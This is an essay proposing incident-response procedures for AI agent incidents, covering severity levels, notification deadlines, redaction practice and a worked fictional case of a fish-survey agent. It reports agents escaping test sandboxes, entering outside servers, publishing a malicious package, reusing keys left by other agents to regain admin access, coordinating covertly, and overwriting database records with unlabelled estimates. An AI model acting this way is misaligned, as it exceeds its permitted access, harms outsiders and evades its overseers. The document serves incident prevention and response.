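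One transcript is limited evidence because it covers only one of the seven runs in Anthropic's incidents. Outsiders also can't repeat the experiments that changed Anthropic's mind unless they can run the same model under similar conditions. A published transcript may also end up in later models' training data, which would make the scenario less useful as a test. Still, one complete record is often more informative than many short excerpts chosen by the company or the investigator, because it includes steps they didn't think were worth quoting.

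Aviation is stricter about some raw evidence. American law forbids the transportation board to release cockpit sound recordings but lets it publish a transcript of the relevant parts. The rule protects the crew's privacy. A model's reasoning doesn't need protection for that reason, but it can contain private information about the people whose systems the model entered. The Opus 4.7 transcripts would be much harder to publish safely than the PyPI one if they include the user data the model downloaded in bulk.

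### What a report may leave out

Victims should usually decide whether a report names them. Hugging Face named itself and gained credit for its openness, but a small firm might lose customers if it were named. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in left out some search terms that mentioned outside services not yet publicly linked to the incident. Readers can't ask an anonymous victim whether the report is accurate, so an outside investigator should learn the names privately and ask the victims whether the account matches their own records.

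A report should also leave out the details of any weakness that nobody has fixed. Security researchers have a well-tested practice of telling the maker, agreeing on a period for repairs, often about 90 days, and then publishing. An incident report can note the omission and give a date for publishing the details, so that the omission doesn't become permanent.

Trade secrets are harder to handle because they have no such expiry date. Anthropic says it cannot publish some information about computing power and training, and explained its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, and it is also a safety concern if faster development is dangerous. But the company that benefits from a redaction also decides whether to make it. In a similar dispute, the transportation board has the final decision by law,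 and can disclose a trade secret to protect health and safety after notifying the company and hearing its objections.

Most incident reports need to disclose fewer trade secrets than a study of research speed does. A company can describe an agent's permissions, the missing alarm or the unchecked connection without revealing how it trains models. The conflict between publication and secrecy becomes serious when investigators trace misconduct to training, as Anthropic's staff partly did with Mythos 5. METR's investigation of the four incidents may therefore face the same kind of redaction as its November assessment.

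### How to declare a redaction

METR's recent reports are useful models for marking what is missing. The Hugging Face report begins with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. When the investigators had to paraphrase an agent's reasoning, they put the paraphrase in curly brackets, and they marked the parts whose meaning they were unsure of. Jurkovic and colleagues were right to disclose Anthropic's veto even though Anthropic had not used it, because readers should know about a power that might have made the reviewers more cautious.

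In the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on it. A table lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions, however, were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Readers know that the main conclusions rest largely on hidden evidence, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted it well, and METR warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations. This arrangement falls well short of what Cotra, who works for METR, had recommended six weeks earlier, but it is much better than an incomplete report that appears complete.

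When a company writes the report itself, an outsider can compare the full and public versions. METR (2025) did this for a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. It concluded that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. METR (2026) did the same for Claude Opus 4.6, this time using four criteria to judge the redactions. Any company could arrange such a check for an incident report, and it would take far less time than a new investigation.

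Outside reviewers should check a public report's wording as well as its deletions. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic hadn't blacked out a sentence, so a reader looking only for redactions would have missed the difference. Similarly, if an outsider had compared Anthropic's first report on its break-ins with the transcripts before publication, they could have asked about the deleted records the report left out.

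## What would a workable procedure look like, from the first alert to the final report?

No existing model is enough on its own. Misconduct inquiries, which secure evidence well, start too late, and biosafety reporting starts early but does little to establish causes. The procedure and severity scale below are a new proposal that borrows from each model. No institution has tried all of it, and several deadlines are judgement calls.

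The framework comes from computer security. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance from NIST, the US government's standards institute. It replaces a 2012 guide written when staff usually dealt with an incident in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues advise sharing lessons as soon as somebody learns them. They describe the decisions an organisation has to make but leave it to set its own deadlines.

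### Before the first alert

Nelson and colleagues want a written policy that names who may disconnect or shut down equipment. Carlucci and colleagues could not find anyone who was given that authority in AI companies' published frameworks. Anyone on duty during an AI experiment should be able to pause a run without asking permission, but only a named incident lead should be able to restart it. A mistaken pause usually delays the work by a few hours, which is less harmful than a restart that repeats the incident. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

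The contact list should include the incident lead, a deputy, someone who can cut network connections at night, and the owner of every outside system the agent may use. People outside the institution also need an address for reporting trouble. Nelson and colleagues give the example of an outsider reporting that one of the organisation's machines is attacking theirs. In the invented fish case, the 140 strangers could reply only to the mailbox the agent was reading, so any message an agent sends should include a human contact.

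The next step, borrowed from biosafety committees, is a short review before the experiment begins. The reviewer records which model will run, which safeguards are off, what the agent can reach and what it must not do. For hacking tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds checks that the test machine is sealed and that the task has a solution. It also recommends phrasing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). A description can be false, as it was in all four of Anthropic's incidents.

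Even careful checks will sometimes fail. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security firm Acalvio, argues that when safety testing depends entirely on the test environment, the environment becomes the vulnerability. Security firms have an interest in making this argument, but the incidents of 2026 support it. An institution also needs monitoring that can stop a run and a copy of the logs that the agent cannot change.

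Staff should also practise finding and stopping every copy of a model, which took OpenAI nine days in July. They could run a timed drill once or twice a year.

### Four levels of severity

Nelson and colleagues advise ranking incidents by factors such as the importance of the affected systems, how far the activity has progressed and how easily the organisation can recover, rather than handling them in the order they arrive. A scale for experimental AI can be simpler, because the most important question on the first day is whether the agent has affected anybody outside the institution.

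| Level | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline for pausing | First notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Near miss | An agent went beyond its task, but a control stopped it or it did no harm | The person running the test | None | Near-miss log, the same day |
| 2. Internal | Harm, or unauthorised access or action, inside the institution's own systems | On-call staff; only the incident lead can let the run continue | 4 hours | Incident lead, within 4 hours |
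| 3. External | An agent harmed an outsider or used an outsider's systems, data or accounts without permission. If safeguards were off, a possible effect is enough | Incident lead, or on-call staff if the lead does not answer | 30 minutes | Affected outsiders, the head of the institution, the model's developer and any testing partner, within 24 hours |
| 4. Spreading | Harm to outsiders is continuing or spreading, somebody's life is at risk, or staff cannot stop the system | Anyone on duty stops it; the head of the institution then takes charge with the incident lead | Immediately | People at risk and the relevant authority, within 1 hour |

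The clock starts with the automatic alert or when the first person notices something, whichever is earlier. Legal deadlines run separately.

Level 4 allows no time for discussion because harm can spread quickly. Fifteen systems ran the malicious package that Anthropic's model published, although it was public for no more than about an hour. The one-hour warning is based on the same case, because a later warning would have reached most of the people affected after the damage was done.

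The 30-minute deadline at level 3 comes from OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts, but here it starts earlier. OpenAI aims to notify someone within 30 minutes, and its deadline for pausing starts only then, so an agent could run for an hour before anyone had to pause it. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers, which would be useful at any institution that runs agents overnight.

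The institution notifies affected outsiders within 24 hours because a stolen password works until its owner cancels it. A day is enough to identify most owners and find their phone numbers, but not to understand the incident.

At level 2 the institution risks only its own systems, so it can take longer. Four hours is short enough for one shift to deal with the alert without handing it to people who know less about it. Staff should log near misses on the day they happen, while they remember the details, and review them weekly so that a faulty test doesn't run for months.

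Deadlines do little good if staff can dismiss an alert too easily. An alert should count as a false positive only if the recorded action did not happen or the written limits of the test allowed it. Under this rule, OpenAI's responders could not have closed the 27 June alert, because leaving messages for other agents on a shared server was not part of the test. Because the classifiers were off and an effect on outsiders was still possible, the alert would have been level 3, and the run would have paused within half an hour.

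Anthropic has had a similar problem in training. Its monitors flagged faulty training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Decisions on the first day

Stopping a run can destroy evidence, because many test machines lose their recent history when they shut down. But if the run continues, the agent may find another victim. Nelson and colleagues describe the same conflict in ordinary attacks, where defenders sometimes divert an intruder into a sandbox to watch what the intruder does. They advise consulting the legal department first and warn that the delay can let the intruder into more systems.

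The incident lead should pause the run first. There is much less reason to keep watching an intruder when it is the institution's own agent, because the laboratory can keep a copy of the model and recreate the situation many times, which defenders can't do with a human attacker. The reruns won't be exact, and some evidence may be lost for good, but an institution should not expose strangers to further harm to get a better record.

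Staff can save most of the evidence by working in the right order. They first cut the agent's outside connections at a point the agent does not control, then suspend the machine without deleting anything and copy its memory and disk. Next, they cancel every password and access token that the agent had or found. If they cannot suspend the machine within a few minutes, they shut it down and accept losing the contents of its memory. If the agent was halfway through changing someone's data, the data may be left inconsistent, so its owner needs to know exactly where the agent stopped.

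Even after an agent has stopped, other agents can use what it left behind. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. One of the agents in AISI's test left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Responders therefore have to search every place the agent could write to, and copy what they find before removing it.

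One named person should take custody of the records from the first alert. Misconduct inquiries also sequester records, but much later in the process. Nelson and colleagues add that responders should record their own actions. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 message stores and removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. Without a log of such changes, an investigator may be unable to tell what the agents did from what the staff did during the clean-up.

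The lead should then notify outsiders early. An early notice may be wrong, but it will probably take the recipient no more than an hour or two to check, while a late one can leave a stolen password working for weeks. The notice should be short and contain only what is known: the times, the accounts or records involved, what the recipient should cancel or check, and whom to telephone. It should not try to explain the model's behaviour. The recipient's reply may also help the institution, as Hugging Face's reply helped OpenAI.

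People told that an AI has broken into their server and that they should change their passwords may reasonably suspect a scam. The notice should contain no links or attachments and refer them to a phone number on the institution's website. If they don't respond to the notice, the company that hosts the server may be able to pass on the warning. Anthropic had not yet reached one of its three victims when it published its first report.

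An institution can usually delay a public announcement for a few days to give victims time to protect themselves. It must announce the incident immediately if it does not know who is at risk, for example because an agent has published something that anybody could have downloaded.

### The inquiries and reports

Once the emergency is over, usually by the second or third day, someone other than the incident lead should take charge, because the institution must now also examine the incident lead's decisions.

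The learning review follows practice in aviation and software engineering. A reviewer from outside the team builds a timeline from the records, interviews the people involved and keeps their statements confidential. The accountability inquiry, which most incidents will not need, follows misconduct procedure. Within a week, an official who has not seen the interviews reads the timeline for signs that anybody was reckless, hid the incident or altered a record. If there are none, the official records why and closes the matter. Otherwise the official opens an inquiry, which has to collect its own statements.

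For level 3 and 4 incidents, the institution should publish a preliminary report within seven days of detection. That deadline comes from American biosafety rules, and Anthropic and AISI both published within it. The preliminary report lists the cause as not yet established. A level 2 incident needs only an internal report.

The final report is due within 60 days of detection. OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after its first notice, and Anthropic (2026) published its revised explanation 41 days after its first report, so 60 days seems realistic for a difficult case. An institution that needs longer should publish its findings so far and set a new date. Nelson and colleagues want an after-action report to cover the response as well as the incident. The final report should therefore explain who saw each warning and what they decided.

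Each fix needs an owner and a date. Ninety days after the final report, someone other than the owner should test whether the fix works, and the institution should publish the result. The US Department of Transportation also has 90 days to answer the accident board's recommendations. Temporary fixes also need an expiry date, because people forget them. Nelson and colleagues mention emergency workarounds that staff must remove within hours and others that may last two weeks.

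Tests can restart before the final report if the incident lead approves each one in writing. OpenAI now decides this separately for each kind of work, and did not automatically clear even its lower-risk hacking tests.

### The fish agent, day by day

Suppose the university has already made its biosafety officer the incident lead for AI experiments. The officer has a phone line for laboratory spills and is used to getting calls before anyone knows how serious an accident is.

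At 08:10 on Tuesday, the doctoral student opens the agent's mailbox and finds a puzzled reply from a stranger, then 140 sent messages. After also seeing the edits to the museum's database, the student pauses the agent at 08:20 and calls the biosafety officer. The officer classifies the incident as level 3 because the agent has damaged an outsider's data.

The information security office copies the mailbox, the transcript and the agent's settings to a store that the research group can't change. It also asks the model's supplier to preserve its own logs. Cancelling the museum login takes longer because the whole group shares it. The officer cancels it even though two colleagues lose access in the middle of their work.

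The student offers to correct the 600 entries immediately. The officer says no because more edits from the same account would make the record harder to read, and the museum should decide how to repair its own database. At 10:15 the officer calls the museum, then sends the entry numbers and the time of each change. The museum hides the entries from the public at 10:40.

That afternoon the officer writes to tell the 140 strangers that an AI agent sent the earlier message, that they need not reply, and that the university will not use any records they sent unless they agree. The legal office checks whether the overwritten entries contain people's names, because names might mean the museum has to report the incident too. The head of the university and the model's supplier get a short notice the same day.

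On Wednesday the museum finds a backup from Sunday. Restoring all of it would erase work that other people did on Monday, so the curators restore only the damaged entries. This works for 588 of them, but colleagues had updated the other 12 on Monday, so the curators have to repair those by hand.

A computer scientist from another department starts the learning review on Thursday with a museum curator. The student tells them that read-only access had been broken for weeks. On Friday the research integrity officer reads the timeline, finds no sign that anybody invented data or hid the event, and closes the matter with a half-page note. The following Tuesday, the university publishes this report:

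| Item | Preliminary report, day 7 |
|---|---|
| Level | 3: an agent damaged an outside organisation's data |
| System | An AI model that the river ecology group was testing as an agent; one run |
| Access and safeguards | An email account and full editing rights to the museum's database. The model's usual safeguards were on. Nobody was monitoring the run overnight |
| Task | Fill gaps in a survey of river fish. Some of the missing records may not exist |
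| Events | Monday, 19:10 to 21:30: the agent sent 140 emails in the group's name. Tuesday, 02:15 to 03:50: it replaced 600 database entries with its own estimates |
| Detection | A member of the group read a reply at 08:10 on Tuesday and paused the agent at 08:20 |
| Known harm | The database showed false entries for about eight hours. Two people downloaded them |
| Who knows | The museum and the 140 recipients, since Tuesday; the two people who downloaded the entries, since Thursday |
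| What the agent wrote | Its reasoning called the new values estimates. It did not label them as estimates in the database |
| Cause | Not yet established |
| Action so far | The university has suspended the agent, cancelled its access and kept the records. The museum has restored 588 entries and is repairing 12 |
| Still unknown | Whether earlier runs changed any entries |
| Next report | By day 60. Contact: the biosafety officer |

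The final report follows on day 45. The reviewers have searched 14 earlier runs and found no other changes. They trace the incident to the broken read-only access, the shared login and a task that rewarded the agent for leaving no gaps. The report doesn't name the student. The university gives each researcher a separate login, limits agents to ten emails a day without approval, and asks the museum to repair the read-only access. On day 135, the information security office tests the repair by trying to edit an entry through the agent's new account, and the edit fails.

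The whole procedure might take two or three weeks of one person's time, spread over several offices. That is a lot for 600 fish records, but most of the work goes into the learning review, which the university could shorten for a simpler case.

### Companies, testing institutes and small groups

A large company needs people on call day and night, and tools that can stop one kind of test everywhere at once. OpenAI is building such tools and adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its incident plan. The protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. It would have covered the message board that staff saw in May and June. But in August OpenAI was still developing the severity levels, and it promised to coordinate notices to affected people only "where appropriate". A fixed deadline would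 leave less room for delay.

The bigger danger in a large company is that each team knows only part of what happened. Nelson and colleagues say that an organisation with several response teams should coordinate them as one body and have them share information. One way is to give related alerts a single incident number that any team can look up. With such a system, OpenAI's leaders might have found the May sighting and the June alert when they opened the server incident on 5 July. A board committee should also receive every level 3 and level 4 report, because managers in a hurry to finish a test have a reason to set the level too low.

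A public testing institute usually runs somebody else's models. It should tell the developer about an incident within 24 hours because other testers may be running the same model under the same conditions. OpenAI heard about AISI's incident after six days. Confidentiality agreements should allow the institute to warn other testers as well. An institute can't credibly be the only judge of its own test, so it needs to agree on an outside reviewer in advance. When AISI published its report, it was still settling the scope of METR's review.

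A small group with no security staff can't watch an agent all night, so it should rely on limits that work without constant monitoring. It can give the agent read-only access, cap its spending and messages, and run it only while somebody is at work. The group's plan can fit on one page that names two people who may stop the agent and one outside contact who can help. According to Nelson and colleagues, that help can come from a parent organisation, a business partner or a contractor. Two small laboratories could also agree to lead each other's learning reviews, which would cost little and give each a reviewer with no stake in the result.

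### When a partner runs the test

Nelson and colleagues say that a contract should define how an organisation and its service provider divide the work of incident response. It should cover how information passes between them, who may act for whom, and whether the provider can shut something down on its own authority.

The case of Anthropic and Irregular shows what can happen when responsibilities are not clearly divided. Anthropic says that neither company knew the test machines were online. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes another part of the problem to human oversight, saying the company believed that a target's made-up name did not belong to any real organisation. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar of the US House of Representatives asks whether anyone collected network logs from the test environments and who, if anybody, was responsible for reviewing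 them. Before the first run, the contract should have specified who was responsible for that review.

Since August, Anthropic has asked partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check that the model is isolated before every evaluation, and to use a monitor that ends a run if the model goes beyond its permitted limits. These rules are sensible for preventing and stopping incidents, but they don't cover who should notify the owner of an outside server that the model has entered.

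The partner that operates the environment should stop the run and preserve the network logs, because it can do both fastest. It should call the other partner within an hour. After that, the institution that holds the transcripts should lead, since they are the best record of whom the agent affected. This would be Anthropic in Anthropic's case and AISI in AISI's. The lead institution should also contact the victims, so that they don't receive two conflicting accounts or none.

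A developer who leads the response may blame the contractor, so a reviewer whom both companies accept should run the learning review. Contracts with partners that work for several developers also need a clause on sharing information. Nelson and colleagues note that a provider can use what it learns from one customer's incident to protect the others, and that the contract should specify what it may share. A contractor should not need permission to send a warning like the one Irregular sent to OpenAI.

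### What to do with thousands of alerts

Automatic monitors can raise far more alerts than people can read. Sidhu and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AI systems and their monitors expand. If a laboratory treats every alert as an incident, its staff will soon be exhausted and close alerts without reading them.

Alerts should be sorted first by what the agent reached. A person should read every alert that involves an outside system, a stolen credential or an attempt to change a log, however many there are. Software can group the rest by test, attempted action and the control that stopped it. For example, 5,000 blocked attempts in a week might form 40 groups. A reviewer then reads one or two full transcripts from each group and logs the group as a single near miss, with the number of attempts and the total number of runs.

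A random sample helps check the grouping. If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen alerts and finds nothing serious, the reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of all the alerts are serious. But this doesn't prove that the week was safe, because 1 per cent of 5,000 alerts is still 50.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare incidents. Anthropic's July search found six harmful runs among 141,006. Someone reading 300 of those runs at random would have had about a 1.3 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic's search worked better because it first filtered the transcripts for signs of internet access. Laboratories should therefore use targeted searches to find incidents, and random samples to estimate how common near misses are and to check what the filters discard.

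Someone should also reread a share of the alerts that colleagues have dismissed, perhaps one in twenty. This might have helped Anthropic notice sooner that its reviewers were approving faulty training tasks.

Near misses are easier to fix in groups, because one open connection or impossible task can cause hundreds of alerts. When Anthropic searched its recent internal tests, it found various sandbox faults that models had exploited without compromising any outside system. It didn't publish how many. Publishing a quarterly list of such groups, with the number of runs in each, would take little extra work and would help other laboratories learn which faults to look for.
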